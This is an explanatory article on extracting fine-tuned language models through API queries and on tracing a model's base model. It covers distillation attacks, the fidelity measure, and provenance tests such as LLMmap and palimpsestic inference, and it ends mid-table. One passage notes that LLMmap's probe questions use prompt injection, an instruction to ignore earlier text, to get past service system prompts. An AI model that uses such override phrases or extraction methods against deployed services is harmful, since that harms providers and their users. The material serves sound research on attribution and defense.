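# Stealing a fine-tuned model through repeated queries, and tracing where a model came from

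## What can be learned or copied by querying a model?

A language model computes its output using weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. Companies that sell such models usually keep the weights on their own machines and offer only query access, which lets customers send text through an application programming interface (API) and read the model's answers. In model extraction, people use those answers to try to recover some of the model's parameters or train a copy that behaves like it. Researchers in a related field try to establish which earlier model a given model came from. Both groups start with a set of chosen inputs and the resulting outputs.

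Suppose that a customer-service software company downloads a public base model, trains it further on several years of its own support conversations, and sells access through an API without telling buyers which base model it used. Intercom did much the same in March 2026, when it began running its support agent on a model named Fin Apex 1.0. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* credits the result to the company's own customer-service data. Intercom told VentureBeat that it had started from an open-weights model, which anybody can download, with hundreds of billions of parameters. It declined to name that model, citing competition and a plan to change base models over time. A week later, Intercom's *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform* announced that the company was opening the model to outside developers, on contracts from $250,000 a year.

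Such secrecy does not always last. In the same month, the coding company Cursor released a model called Composer 2, and users soon spotted references to Kimi, a family of open models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that Cursor then confirmed it had built on Kimi K2.5. A Cursor vice-president said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing effort.

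### From a base model to an answer

*New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into three stages. Pre-training starts from random weights and runs for weeks or months on a large, varied dataset to produce a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, at much lower cost. Inference is the use of the model, during which its weights stay fixed. The customer-service company pays for fine-tuning and inference but gets the pre-training free.

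The company can fine-tune by updating every weight, or it can leave the base model's weights unchanged and train a low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adapter. For example, if a weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, the adapter replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only B and A, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. A company that uses LoRA keeps only a small part of its model secret, since anyone who identifies the base model can download the rest. The secret part's small size doesn't by itself make it easy to reconstruct from the model's answers.

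The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If only three tokens could follow "Your refund is", say "approved", "pending" and "denied", with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Their log-probabilities, which are the natural logarithms of those numbers, would be −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Adding the same constant to all three logits wouldn't change the probabilities, so someone who sees the log-probabilities can work out the logits only up to a constant. The software then picks a token, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

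A stranger can learn much more from an API that shows more of this calculation. If the API returns only text, each reply is one draw, so estimating the 0.665 requires sending the same prompt many times and counting the results. After 100 repetitions, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.05. Reducing that to 0.001 would take roughly 220,000 repetitions. An API that returns log-probabilities provides the figure in one reply.

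APIs that return log-probabilities usually give them for each output token and a few likely alternatives, as OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists a documented limit of 20 alternatives per token for OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and warns that some reasoning models may restrict the option. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested every endpoint on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, and found that 164 of the 710 that answered (23%) returned log-probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google has since withdrawn them from its Gemini models, starting with 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. Complete logits are normally available only to someone who runs the model.

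Someone querying a model from outside usually reaches it through a service. The company may put hidden instructions (a system prompt) before each customer's message, adjust how random the model's word selection is, and filter both questions and answers, so two services can answer differently even when they run the same model with the same weights. *AdaptPrint* (2026) therefore treats the output as a product of both the model and its configuration.

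### Three aims

A person who queries the company's API may only want to know which base model the company started from. They send the same questions to candidate base models and look for the one whose answers most closely resemble the API's. If this works, they learn which base model was used, and its weights may be public, but they don't obtain what the company added through fine-tuning.

An attacker may instead try to recover a model's parameters by treating each output as an equation in which the parameters are the unknowns. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) call complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, though parts of a model have been recovered.

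An attacker may instead want a working copy of the model, without caring how the original is built. In the procedure described by the same survey, the attacker writes prompts x, collects the target's answers M(x), and adjusts the weights of their own model M′ to minimize the total difference between M′(x) and M(x) over all the collected pairs. This is distillation, with the company's model as teacher and the attacker's as student. In its original form, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities; when an API returns only text, it trains on the text. Developers also distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the technique does not by itself imply wrongdoing. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates the difficulty of this kind of attack as low to moderate where the provider sets no access controls or query limits, and its consequences as high. This rating is expert judgment, not based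 on a measurement of how much ability a copy acquires.

The copy can start from a different base model than the original did. The two may then behave alike on support questions even though their weights have no common history.

### How close is a copy?

Whether a copy counts as good depends on what its maker wants it for. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, proposed the standard classification, working with classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes:

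- **Task accuracy** is the probability that the copy gives the correct answer on inputs from the task.
- **Fidelity** is the probability that the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong, on inputs from some chosen distribution.
- **Functional equivalence** requires the copy to give the same output as the original on every possible input.

Say the company's model sorts messages by whether they need a human agent, and it is right on 90 of 100 test messages. Copy A is right on the same 90 and repeats 8 of the 10 mistakes. Copy B is right on 87 of the 90 and repeats only 2 of the mistakes.

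| | Correct where the original is correct | Correct where the original is wrong | Task accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 90 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 92% | 98% |
| Copy B | 87 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 95% | 89% |

Copy B performs the task better, but Copy A matches the original more closely. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes between theft and reconnaissance. An attacker whose goal is theft would choose B, because he wants to stop paying for the API. One whose goal is reconnaissance would choose A, so that he can study it in private for inputs that will also fool the original.

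If the original model answers a question correctly, a copy agrees with it exactly when the copy is also correct. The copy's accuracy and fidelity can therefore differ only because of the original's mistakes, and by no more than the original's error rate. Two good models built independently will agree on most easy questions, so their shared correct answers are weak evidence of a common origin. Shared mistakes are better evidence, unless other models commonly make them too.

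An accurate copy of an image classifier can take few queries. Jagielski and colleagues trained an original on the CIFAR-10 set of small pictures, where it reached 95.75% accuracy. They then gave an attacker the same 50,000 training pictures without their labels. The attacker used a method that also learns from unlabelled pictures. With the original's answers to 250 pictures, the copy reached 87.98% accuracy and 88.79% fidelity. With 4,000 answers, it reached 93.29% accuracy and 93.99% fidelity. A copy trained only on the 4,000 answered pictures reached 86.51% accuracy, less than the copy made with 250 answers and the unlabelled pictures.

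The fidelity of a copy trained from examples has a limit. Using a set of clothing pictures, the researchers repeatedly trained copies from the same labelled data, changing only the random choices made during training, and the copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of test pictures. When they matched the original's random choices, leaving only small irregularities in the processor's arithmetic, agreement rose to 93.7%. On pictures altered to mislead the classifier, agreement was between 65% and 74%. An attacker who learns from examples can therefore know everything about the original's training and still not achieve functional equivalence.

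Queries cannot recover a model's exact weights. For a common type of neuron, multiplying the bias and all the incoming weights by a positive number and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number leaves every output of the network unchanged. No query can distinguish the two versions, so an attacker can at most obtain a functionally equivalent model. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that even functional equivalence would require an astronomical number of queries for some small networks, because a response can be confined to a tiny region of the input space.

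This scheme is harder to apply to language models. The experiments compared single labels, but two support answers can differ in every sentence and still give the same advice. A claim about the fidelity of a copied language model means little unless we know whether agreement meant matching the next token, the whole wording or the decision about a refund.

### Who asks, and with what

What an attacker can do depends on his resources as well as his aim. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists query budget, computing power, time and access to similar data among his constraints, and the same categories apply to people with honest purposes. Here, "thief" means someone who wants a free substitute for the service, and "rival" means someone who sells a competing product and may be content to learn how the company built its product.

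| Who asks | What they want | What they see | What they know beforehand | How many queries they can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | A working copy | Text; top log-probabilities if the API returns them | The task; perhaps unlabelled messages of the same kind | Many, as long as they cost less than building the model and escape notice |
| Rival | The name of the base model; perhaps a copy | The same as the thief; also the weights and full logits of any public candidate | A list of candidate base models; its own support records | Few for a name, many for a copy |
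| Owner looking for a copy | Proof that a suspect model derives from its own | Weights and full logits of its own model; usually only text from the suspect | Its own training data, its model's known mistakes, any fingerprint it trained in | Few to moderate; the suspect's operator may charge or block it |
| Auditor | A check on the declared origin | Text and log-probabilities, or the weights if the developer grants access | The declared base model and unrelated models for comparison | As many as the audit's budget covers |
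| Customer | Assurance that the API serves the model it advertises | Text; the token counts on the bill | The advertised name; perhaps a trusted source of the same model | Few, since the customer pays for each one |

The budget column matters because both thieves and customers have reasons to limit their queries. Yang and colleagues cap a thief's budget at the cost of building an equivalent model, since copying makes no sense beyond that point. Jagielski and Papernot add that the risk of detection grows with every query. For customers, *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) notes that each further call makes the check more accurate but also more expensive.

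An auditor with access to a model's weights can inspect its parameters and intermediate calculations directly. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) judges methods of this kind more reliable than those that rely on queries, because outputs vary from one sample to the next while the weights stay the same. However, in the experiments of *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), weight-based methods designed for text models did poorly at identifying models that also process images.

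Token counts are easy to get from a customer's bill, but they can also mislead someone trying to trace a model's origin. They reflect how the service splits text into tokens, and models of one family often split it in the same way. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports that a test based on these counts was perfect on the cases used to develop it but, on new cases, detected only half of the related pairs it could assess.

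### Three meanings of attribution

Suppose the company's service tells a customer that refunds take nine days. An investigator might try to find out which base model the company fine-tuned (lineage attribution), who sent the service 50,000 questions about refunds last weekend (campaign attribution), or which of the old support conversations led the model to say nine days (tracing an output to its training data).

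The literature does not use terms such as "attribution" and "versioning" consistently. *Model Lakes* (Pal, Bau and Miller, 2024) uses "attribution" for questions about why a model produced a given output, including the influence of its training data, and "versioning" for the search for a model's ancestors. It also distinguishes three sources of knowledge about a model: its recorded history, its internal structure and its observable behaviour, which is the only one available through queries.

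Tracing a model's lineage and identifying who ran a query campaign require different evidence. To find out who sent the 50,000 questions, the company would check its records of accounts, payments, network addresses and request times. It could not tell from those records whether the sender trained a model on the answers. Comparing two models' behaviour may suggest that one learned from the other, but it cannot show who collected the answers or which account they used. Supporting an accusation that a particular firm distilled a particular model, as AI companies alleged in 2025 and 2026, requires both kinds of evidence.

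Even within lineage, "derived from" covers two relationships. A fine-tuned model starts with its base model's weights and changes them, while a distilled student copies only its teacher's behaviour and has its own base model. If a thief fine-tunes one public model on answers from a service built on another, a test might correctly identify either public model as an ancestor.

### One set of answers, several uses

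Someone who sends the company's API 1,000 support questions and stores the replies can compare them with the replies of twenty public base models to try to identify which one the company fine-tuned. They can also fine-tune their own model on the 1,000 pairs of questions and replies. If they sell that model, the company can ask it the same questions and look for the unusual mistakes that the company's own model makes.

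The best questions differ somewhat for each purpose. To identify the base model, a thief needs questions that the candidate models answer differently, even if no customer would ask them. To copy the fine-tuned model, the thief needs questions that cover the work it does. To detect copies, the company needs replies that an unrelated model would rarely give, since otherwise it will often accuse innocent competitors. Experiments are needed to find out how far one set of answers can serve all these purposes, and whether knowing the base model would let the thief make a copy with fewer queries.

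## Can a fine-tuned model's answers reveal its base model?

An outsider trying to identify the customer-service company's base model should mostly avoid asking about support topics such as refunds. The company fine-tuned its model on support conversations, so its answers to support questions differ most from the base model's. A request to finish a line of Python is more likely to get the answer the base model would have given. For the same reason, Dhanani and Rafi (2022), in *Artificial Interrogation for Attributing Language Models*, would ask about literature if a model had been fine-tuned on medical text.

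### Why fine-tuning leaves traces

The arithmetic of training gives a reason to expect this. Take a single weight matrix W inside the network, which multiplies an incoming vector x, the network's internal representation of some text. In its simplest form, fine-tuning adds one term to W for every training example i:

ΔW = −η Σ_i δ_i x_iᵀ

Here η is the step size, x_i is the vector that example i sends into the matrix, and δ_i is the error at the matrix's output. When a new prompt sends in the vector x, the output shifts by

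ΔW x = −η Σ_i δ_i (x_i · x)

The product x_i · x is large when the new vector points in the same direction as the training example's vector, and zero when the two are at right angles. Fine-tuning therefore causes a large shift for prompts that resemble the training data and none for prompts that have nothing in common with it. In practice all text shares some features, such as grammar and common words, so fine-tuning also changes answers to prompts unlike its training data, but usually by less.

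Several traits of a base model tend to survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually keeps the tokeniser and its vocabulary, including the special tokens that separate one text from the next during training. Pre-training data stop at some date, so a model that finished pre-training in 2019 had no data about COVID-19. They also cover some languages well and others hardly at all. Given the same opening words, a fine-tuned model sometimes continues exactly as its base does. In *Matching Pairs*, Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023) also note that fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, an older language model, often inherit its architectural limit of 512 input tokens.

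Fine-tuning can erase any of these except the architectural ones, and the stated subject of the training data doesn't reliably indicate which ones it will erase. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) put the same eight questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model from Meta, and to five models that other developers had fine-tuned from it. They then measured how much each fine-tuned model's answers differed from the original's. The answers differed least for a model whose developer had only removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They differed most for UltraMedical, a model fine-tuned on medical data, although none of the eight questions was about medicine. UltraMedical described itself as a product of OpenAI and worded its refusals differently from the original. Pasquini and colleagues found similar false claims in several other models and usually attributed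 them to training on text generated by OpenAI's models. If UltraMedical's training data included such text, that data was relevant to questions about the model's maker, despite its medical subject.

### The Attribution Challenge

In August 2022, MITRE, Microsoft, Schmidt Futures, Robust Intelligence, the Lincoln Network and Hugging Face opened a public contest, the Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge, at the DEF CON hacker convention. *Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* (Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Contestants had five weeks to match twelve anonymous fine-tuned models with a list of twelve public base models. Two of the anonymous models came from GPT-2, one came from none of the listed base models, and none came from Meta's OPT-350M, which was on the list.

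The organisers imagined an investigator who can reach an adversary's model only through its API and wants to avoid notice. They ranked entries by the number of correct matches and broke ties in favour of the contestant who had made fewer calls to the fine-tuned models. If entries were still tied, the earlier submission won. Calls to the base models did not count, and contestants could also download those models and study them.

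The contest API returned only text, sampled at a temperature of 3, which means the logits were divided by 3 before the softmax. In the refund example, this would lower the probability of "approved" from 0.665 to 0.45 and raise that of "denied" from 0.090 to 0.23. Unlikely words therefore came up often, and the same prompt could return very different text on two calls.

Thirteen teams submitted answers. The winner matched seven of the twelve models.

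| Entry | Approach | Correct, of 12 | Calls to the fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Manual | 7 | 1,212 |
| Second | Manual | 6 | 168 |
| Third | Manual | 6 | 244 |
| Fourth (Dhanani and Rafi) | Automated | 6 | 1,084 |
| Organisers' own baseline | Automated | 6 | 500,000 |

Random guessing would get about one match right, which is what one contestant got without making any calls. Seven correct matches is far better, though it still leaves five models unidentified.

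The top three teams wrote prompts by hand and read the replies. They asked about the current president and COVID-19 to estimate when a model's training data ended. They tried Chinese and Indian languages because the base models' documentation lists the languages each one covers. One contestant inserted special tokens belonging to particular models and watched how the replies changed. Two contestants also used the server's behavior rather than the models' answers, matching a pair of the anonymous models with the largest candidates because they took much longer to load and failed more often.

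Contestants who worked manually had an advantage because they could use anything in the public documentation, and a single distinctive reply could be enough to make a match. The automated entries used only the similarity between texts, which the high temperature probably obscured. With only twelve candidates, contestants could also work by elimination. Merkhofer and colleagues doubt that such methods would work with many candidates, especially ones with overlapping training data. The manual teams' lead was small. The winner had one more match than the best automated entry, and the second and third teams beat that entry only on the number of calls.

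Some models were much easier to identify than others. Nine teams recognised the model fine-tuned from CodeGen, which wrote computer code, and nine recognised the one fine-tuned from XLNet, which repeated itself just as its base did. Nobody identified a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on COVID-19 research papers. Asking it about the pandemic would have been misleading, because a model with an old base normally lacks those facts, but this one had learned them during fine-tuning.

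### "Artificial Interrogation"

The fourth-placed entry, by Dhanani and Rafi, used an automated method. They didn't know what any of the anonymous models had learned in fine-tuning, so they chose varied questions, hoping that most would fall outside each model's new speciality. They took nine prompts from each of ten public datasets, which included film reviews, reading-comprehension exercises, translation data and questions about everyday physics.

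They sent the 90 prompts to all twelve base models and labelled each of the 1,080 replies with the model that produced it. They then trained a text classifier on these replies. The classifier is a small neural network that scores how likely each base model is to have produced a given reply. They sent the same 90 prompts to every anonymous model, ran the replies through the classifier, and averaged each base model's scores over the 90 replies. For each anonymous model, they chose the base model with the highest average.

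The researchers also tried three other methods. The first used scores developed for machine translation to compare the wording of two replies. The second compared the vocabulary of each reply with that of all the text a base model had generated. The third trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each base model, and it was the only one of the three that could reject every candidate.

Until the organisers published the solution, Dhanani and Rafi had to test their methods on their own material. Accuracy ranged from 7.1% to 10.1%, compared with 8.3% for guessing among twelve models. Yet the classifier they submitted identified six of the twelve contest models correctly, which guessing would do about twice in 10,000 attempts. Dhanani and Rafi don't explain the gap. One possible reason is that the classifier's tests scored single replies, while the contest entry averaged 90, and a slight advantage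 on each reply can add up to a correct match. The test accuracies are too close to chance to predict how the method would do on other models.

### "Matching Pairs": one classifier per candidate

Foley and colleagues, mostly at IBM Research, developed the idea of separate classifiers further. They collected ten base models, most of them from the contest, and one public fine-tuned version of each. For every base model b they trained a classifier h_b that reads a prompt with its reply and returns 1 if the reply looks like b's work and 0 if it doesn't. To trace a fine-tuned model f, they sent it a set of prompts P and chose the base model with the most votes:

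choose the b that maximises Σ_{p in P} h_b(f(p))

Suppose the stranger has three candidates, A, B and C, for the customer-service company's base model and sends five prompts.

| Prompt | Vote for A | Vote for B | Vote for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a sentence in Hindi | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete a line of Python | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Name the current president | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Continue a court ruling | 1 | 0 | 0 |
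| Explain how refunds work | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The stranger would name A. The classifiers run independently, so a reply can get several votes or none. Fine-tuning had changed the answer to the refund question, so the classifiers matched it to the wrong candidates.

Three votes against two is weak evidence, but more prompts can strengthen it. If A's classifier votes for 60% of the replies and B's for 40%, then over 150 prompts they would collect about 90 and 60 votes, a gap of roughly three and a half standard deviations if the errors are independent. But more prompts won't correct a classifier's lasting bias, for example towards any short reply. The vote also always produces a winner, even when the true base model isn't on the list, and it doesn't provide a false positive rate, as a statistical test of derivation can.

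The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. Foley and colleagues compared the base models' training datasets and picked 150 prompts typical of only some of them, such as text in particular languages. They also drew 10,000 ordinary prompts from The Pile, a large public collection of training text. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train a program to select from the 150, with one point for a reply that led to a correct attribution and a penalty of ten for a wrong one. Classifiers that used only prompts from The Pile were erratic, tracing one model with 1,000 prompts, six with 2,000 and four with 10,000. Classifiers did best when trained first on replies to The Pile's prompts and then on replies to the hand-picked ones.

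Foley and colleagues also varied what the investigator knows. With "universal knowledge", he can examine the base models closely and practise on other models fine-tuned from them. With "restricted knowledge", he can only send the base models prompts and read the replies.

| Method | Knowledge | Traced, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model that finds the replies least surprising | Universal | 1 |
| Rules from the contest's winning entry | Universal | 5 |
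| Classifiers trained on other fine-tuned models' replies | Universal | 6 |
| Base model that most often gives the identical reply | Restricted | 5 |
| Classifiers trained on base models' replies, hand-picked prompts | Restricted | 6 |
| The same, trained first on The Pile's prompts | Restricted | 8 |

Surprisingly, the best method needed the least knowledge. Foley and colleagues suggest that training on other fine-tuned models adds noise, because each fine-tuning changes a model differently. Two models fine-tuned from the same base can therefore differ more from each other than either does from the base. The contest winner's rules, which had identified seven of twelve models, identified only five of ten here. They failed, for example, on a fine-tuned DistilGPT2 that answered in short sentences much like those of DialoGPT, a conversational model.

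The method succeeded on eight of ten models, which is a small sample. If these models were typical, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The test also left out the hardest case in the contest, in which a model's base is not among the candidates.

Foley and colleagues also tested what makes a model hard to trace. They fine-tuned two base models on film reviews, product reviews, a collection of language-understanding tasks and text in Tajik, varying the length of training and the amount of data. The kind of data had more effect than the amount of training. Fine-tuning on Tajik made one of the base models, Multilingual-MiniLM, much harder to recognise. Its pre-training data contained no Tajik but probably had a good deal in common with the reviews. The customer-service company's model should therefore be easier to trace if its support conversations are in ordinary English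 than if they are in a language that was rare in its base model's pre-training data.

### LLMmap: recognising a known version

The contest's candidates were small models that mostly continued a text. Services today run chat models behind system prompts, and a user may want to know exactly which release is answering. Pasquini and colleagues designed a tool for this, also named LLMmap, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

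Asking a model what it is rarely works. Few of the models that Pasquini and colleagues tested gave their own name, and only one gave its exact version. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt. A wrong answer can still help identify a model if that model gives it consistently and other models don't.

Pasquini and colleagues state two requirements for a good question q. If d measures the distance between two answers, v and v′ are different versions, and s and s′ are different ways of setting up the same version, then q should make

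- d(v(q), v′(q)) large on average, so that different versions give different answers;
- d(s(v(q)), s′(v(q))) small on average, so that one version gives similar answers in every service that uses it.

Requests for bomb-making instructions meet both conditions fairly well, because most chat models refuse them whatever the system prompt says but word the refusal differently.

The researchers wrote and generated about 50 promising questions and tested them. A greedy search picked the question that identified models best, then the one that added most to it, and so on. Some questions that did badly alone were chosen because they separated models that the others confused. The final eight include a request for bomb-making instructions, questions about the size and end date of the training data, a true-or-false question about climate change, and a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish.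 Three others open with a string of brackets and an instruction to ignore everything before it. This technique, called prompt injection, makes the answer depend less on the service's hidden instructions. It raised accuracy by 4% for a question about who created the model.

A small neural network then identifies the model version from the eight questions and their answers. To prepare it for different services, Pasquini and colleagues ran each of 42 models under 75 set-ups, drawn from a pool of system prompts, sampling settings, templates that insert retrieved documents, and templates that ask for step-by-step reasoning. They tested it with system prompts and templates that it had not been trained on. It identified the right version 95.3% of the time on average with all eight questions, and about 90% of the time with only three. Specially chosen questions mainly reduce the number of questions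 needed, since 30 instructions picked at random from an ordinary training set also reached about 90%.

### A known version and an unseen fine-tune

The 95.3% figure applies to a closed set, in which the model being identified is always one of the 42 versions the network was trained on. The customer-service company's model would not be on any such list. LLMmap has a second mode for new models, which turns the eight answers into a signature of 384 numbers and finds the closest signature in a database. Models can be added to the database without retraining. When Pasquini and colleagues left a model out of training but put its signature in the database, the tool recognised it 81% of the time. They also trained a separate classifier to detect models with no signature in the database, and it was right in 82% of cases, against 50% for guessing. Neither figure measures whether the tool can identify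 the base model of a private fine-tune.

The two tasks can conflict. In the closed set, LLMmap was least accurate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at 85%, mainly because it confused the model with relatives such as Smaug, which Abacus AI had fine-tuned from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. That confusion would be useful to someone tracing Smaug's lineage, but LLMmap is trained to avoid it by pushing the two models' signatures apart.

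*Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tested several methods on 22 public models whose documentation supports a direct parent. Each method ranked 19 candidate parents, including close relatives of the right one. LLMmap, which uses only text output, ranked the true parent first for 5 of the 22 models and among the top three for 11. ZeroPrint, which also uses only text, ranked it first for 7. A simple baseline that counted how often two models chose the same option on multiple-choice questions got 14 right, but it used 13,594 prompts per model (971 questions in 14 variants each). With the same prompts, the paper's own method got all 22 right. It requires the probability of each option and compares how those probabilities change when the question is slightly altered. Its perfect score needs confirmation elsewhere because its designers also built the benchmark, but the comparison does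 show that a method can be excellent at identifying model versions and poor at identifying parents.

### Identification from text alone in 2026

Methods that recognise known models can now work from very few queries. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, asked 51 models to write 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 on instinct. Models are bad at producing random numbers, and each tends towards particular numbers and orderings. A classifier named the right model 92.7% of the time from one such reply and 97.1% from four. Here too, the classifier had seen every model in training, and the prompts were the same. According to Meng and colleagues, a similar method named FLIPS, which asks for sequences of two symbols, was less than 70% accurate on a single query when choosing among 237 models and configurations.

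Ordinary prose can also identify a model's family, without any special prompt. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts from one model in each of eight families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. A simple classifier picked the right family from a single answer 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They then had another model paraphrase every answer, and they cut words from the beginning and end and removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation. The classifier was still right 56% of the time, which means that much of the signal was in the choice of words and content.

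Closely related models were harder to tell apart. When the classifier had to choose between two Llama models, it was right 61% to 72% of the time, depending on the pair, compared with 50% for guessing. Modarres and colleagues could also distinguish LoRA-adapted versions of one base model from each other. This means that the text contains fine detail, but also that even a small adapter alters the pattern that someone tracing the base model is trying to match. These results suggest that a stranger who reads only the customer-service company's replies has a fair chance of naming the family of its base model, and a much smaller chance of naming the exact release.

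Similar answers also don't show how two models are related, since either may be the parent of the other, or both may descend from a third. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a way to tell parent from child using log-probabilities. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples, and any model later fine-tuned from it inherits the increase. A child therefore has the increases from both its parent's training and its own, while the parent has only the first. In tests on 25 family trees built from three base models, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time. The tests used the actual fine-tuning examples as probes, which an outsider would not normally have. They also required the log-probabilities of text chosen by the investigator, which an API that returns only replies does not provide.

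## How certain can a finding about a model's origin be?

A vote among classifiers can attribute the unknown model to a candidate, such as A, but it doesn't provide an error rate. That may be enough for someone who is merely curious, but not for A's developer if A's licence requires commercial users to credit the model and a customer-service company denies using it. Before accusing the company, the developer needs the false positive rate, which is how often the method would point to A if the company's model had nothing to do with A.

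### Comparing a suspect with unrelated models

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, count how often a suspect model g and its supposed parent f choose the same next token. They send both models T short random prompts and compare only the first token of each reply:

μ = (1/T) Σ_j 1[f(x_j) = g(x_j)]

The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The method uses each model's most probable token. An investigator with a text-only API can find this token by repeating a prompt and taking the most common reply. The method avoids prompts that almost every model would continue the same way.

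A high μ is weak evidence on its own that g derives from f, because unrelated models also agree on many prompts. So the researchers also measure how often g agrees with control models that have similar abilities to f but are clearly not ancestors of g. They report that g derives from f only if g agrees with f significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose A's developer sends 1,000 prompts. The company's model agrees with A on 72% of them and with the closest control on 60%. The average of the two rates is 66%, so a two-proportion test gives

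z = (0.72 − 0.60) / √(0.66 × 0.34 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 5.7

If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in A's favour would occur less than once in 100 million tests. Each additional control adds a comparison that could give a wrong result by chance, so Nikolić and colleagues adjust the thresholds to keep the overall risk of such an error at 5%. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005 and the largest at most 0.05.

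These probabilities account only for chance in the choice of prompts. They support the claim that the company's model resembles A more than it resembles the controls. Inferring from this that the company built its model on A depends on the controls, and no formula gives the error rate of that inference.

The researchers estimated that error rate on two collections of public models from Hugging Face. BENCH-A has 100 models derived from ten pre-trained ones, with 1 to 4 billion parameters each. BENCH-B has 383 derived models and 57 pre-trained ones, all smaller than those in BENCH-A. Precision is the share of reported derivations that were correct, and recall is the share of true derivations that the test found.

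| Prompts per model | BENCH-A precision | BENCH-A recall | BENCH-B precision | BENCH-B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Testing with more prompts revealed more derivations but made the reports slightly less reliable. Extra data usually reduces both false positives and false negatives in a statistical test, but here it also makes small similarities significant, and some of those come from similar training data or a similar purpose rather than derivation.

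The choice of controls had a much larger effect. The figures in the table come from tests that used every pre-trained model in the collection as a control. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on BENCH-A and below 10% on BENCH-B, which includes specialised models for medicine and programming. Two independent programming models agree often, and if all the controls are general models, that agreement looks like descent. The test can also miss a true derivation if one of the controls secretly derives from A, because that control will agree with the company's model nearly as often as A does.

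The test needs fewer prompts if they are chosen carefully. For each prompt, the researchers drew 64 candidates at random and kept the one on which the known models disagreed most. With 500 prompts chosen this way, the test was about as accurate as with 3,000 random ones, but these prompts no longer meet the assumptions behind the p-values. The researchers also assumed that the suspect's developer wasn't trying to evade the test. A developer who expected the test could alter its model's outputs to look less like A's.

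### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found two independently trained models for which the comparison with controls gives the wrong result. Both are 1.4-billion-parameter models from Pythia, a family of open research models. One was trained on The Pile and the other on a copy of The Pile without duplicates. They agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while the first model agreed with one of its own fine-tuned versions on only 77.1%. The test would classify the two independent models as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The prompts came from The Pile, so ordinary prompts might have produced less agreement.

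Their own test relies on the order of the training texts, which developers normally shuffle. A model remembers texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones, so the order leaves a faint trace that fine-tuned versions inherit. The test is named after the palimpsest, a parchment that still shows traces of writing under a newer text. A model from an independent run would not be expected to remember A's late texts better than its early ones, even if it trained on exactly the same texts.

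A's developer takes a random sample of its training texts x_i, each with the time t_i at which A saw it. It obtains the log-probability that the suspect gives each text, subtracts the log-probability from an unrelated reference model to allow for some texts being easier to predict, and computes a rank correlation:

r = ρ(log p_suspect(x_i) − log p_reference(x_i), t_i)

If the suspect is independent of A's training run, r differs from zero only by chance, and the likely size of such differences is known. For n texts, the test statistic is roughly r√n. The correlations are usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With r = 0.01, 10,000 texts give a statistic of 1, which could easily arise by chance, while a million texts give 10, which almost never would.

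Kuditipudi and colleagues built four versions for different kinds of access. All of them require A's training order.

| Version | What the investigator gets from the suspect | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Scores for chosen texts | p of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models |
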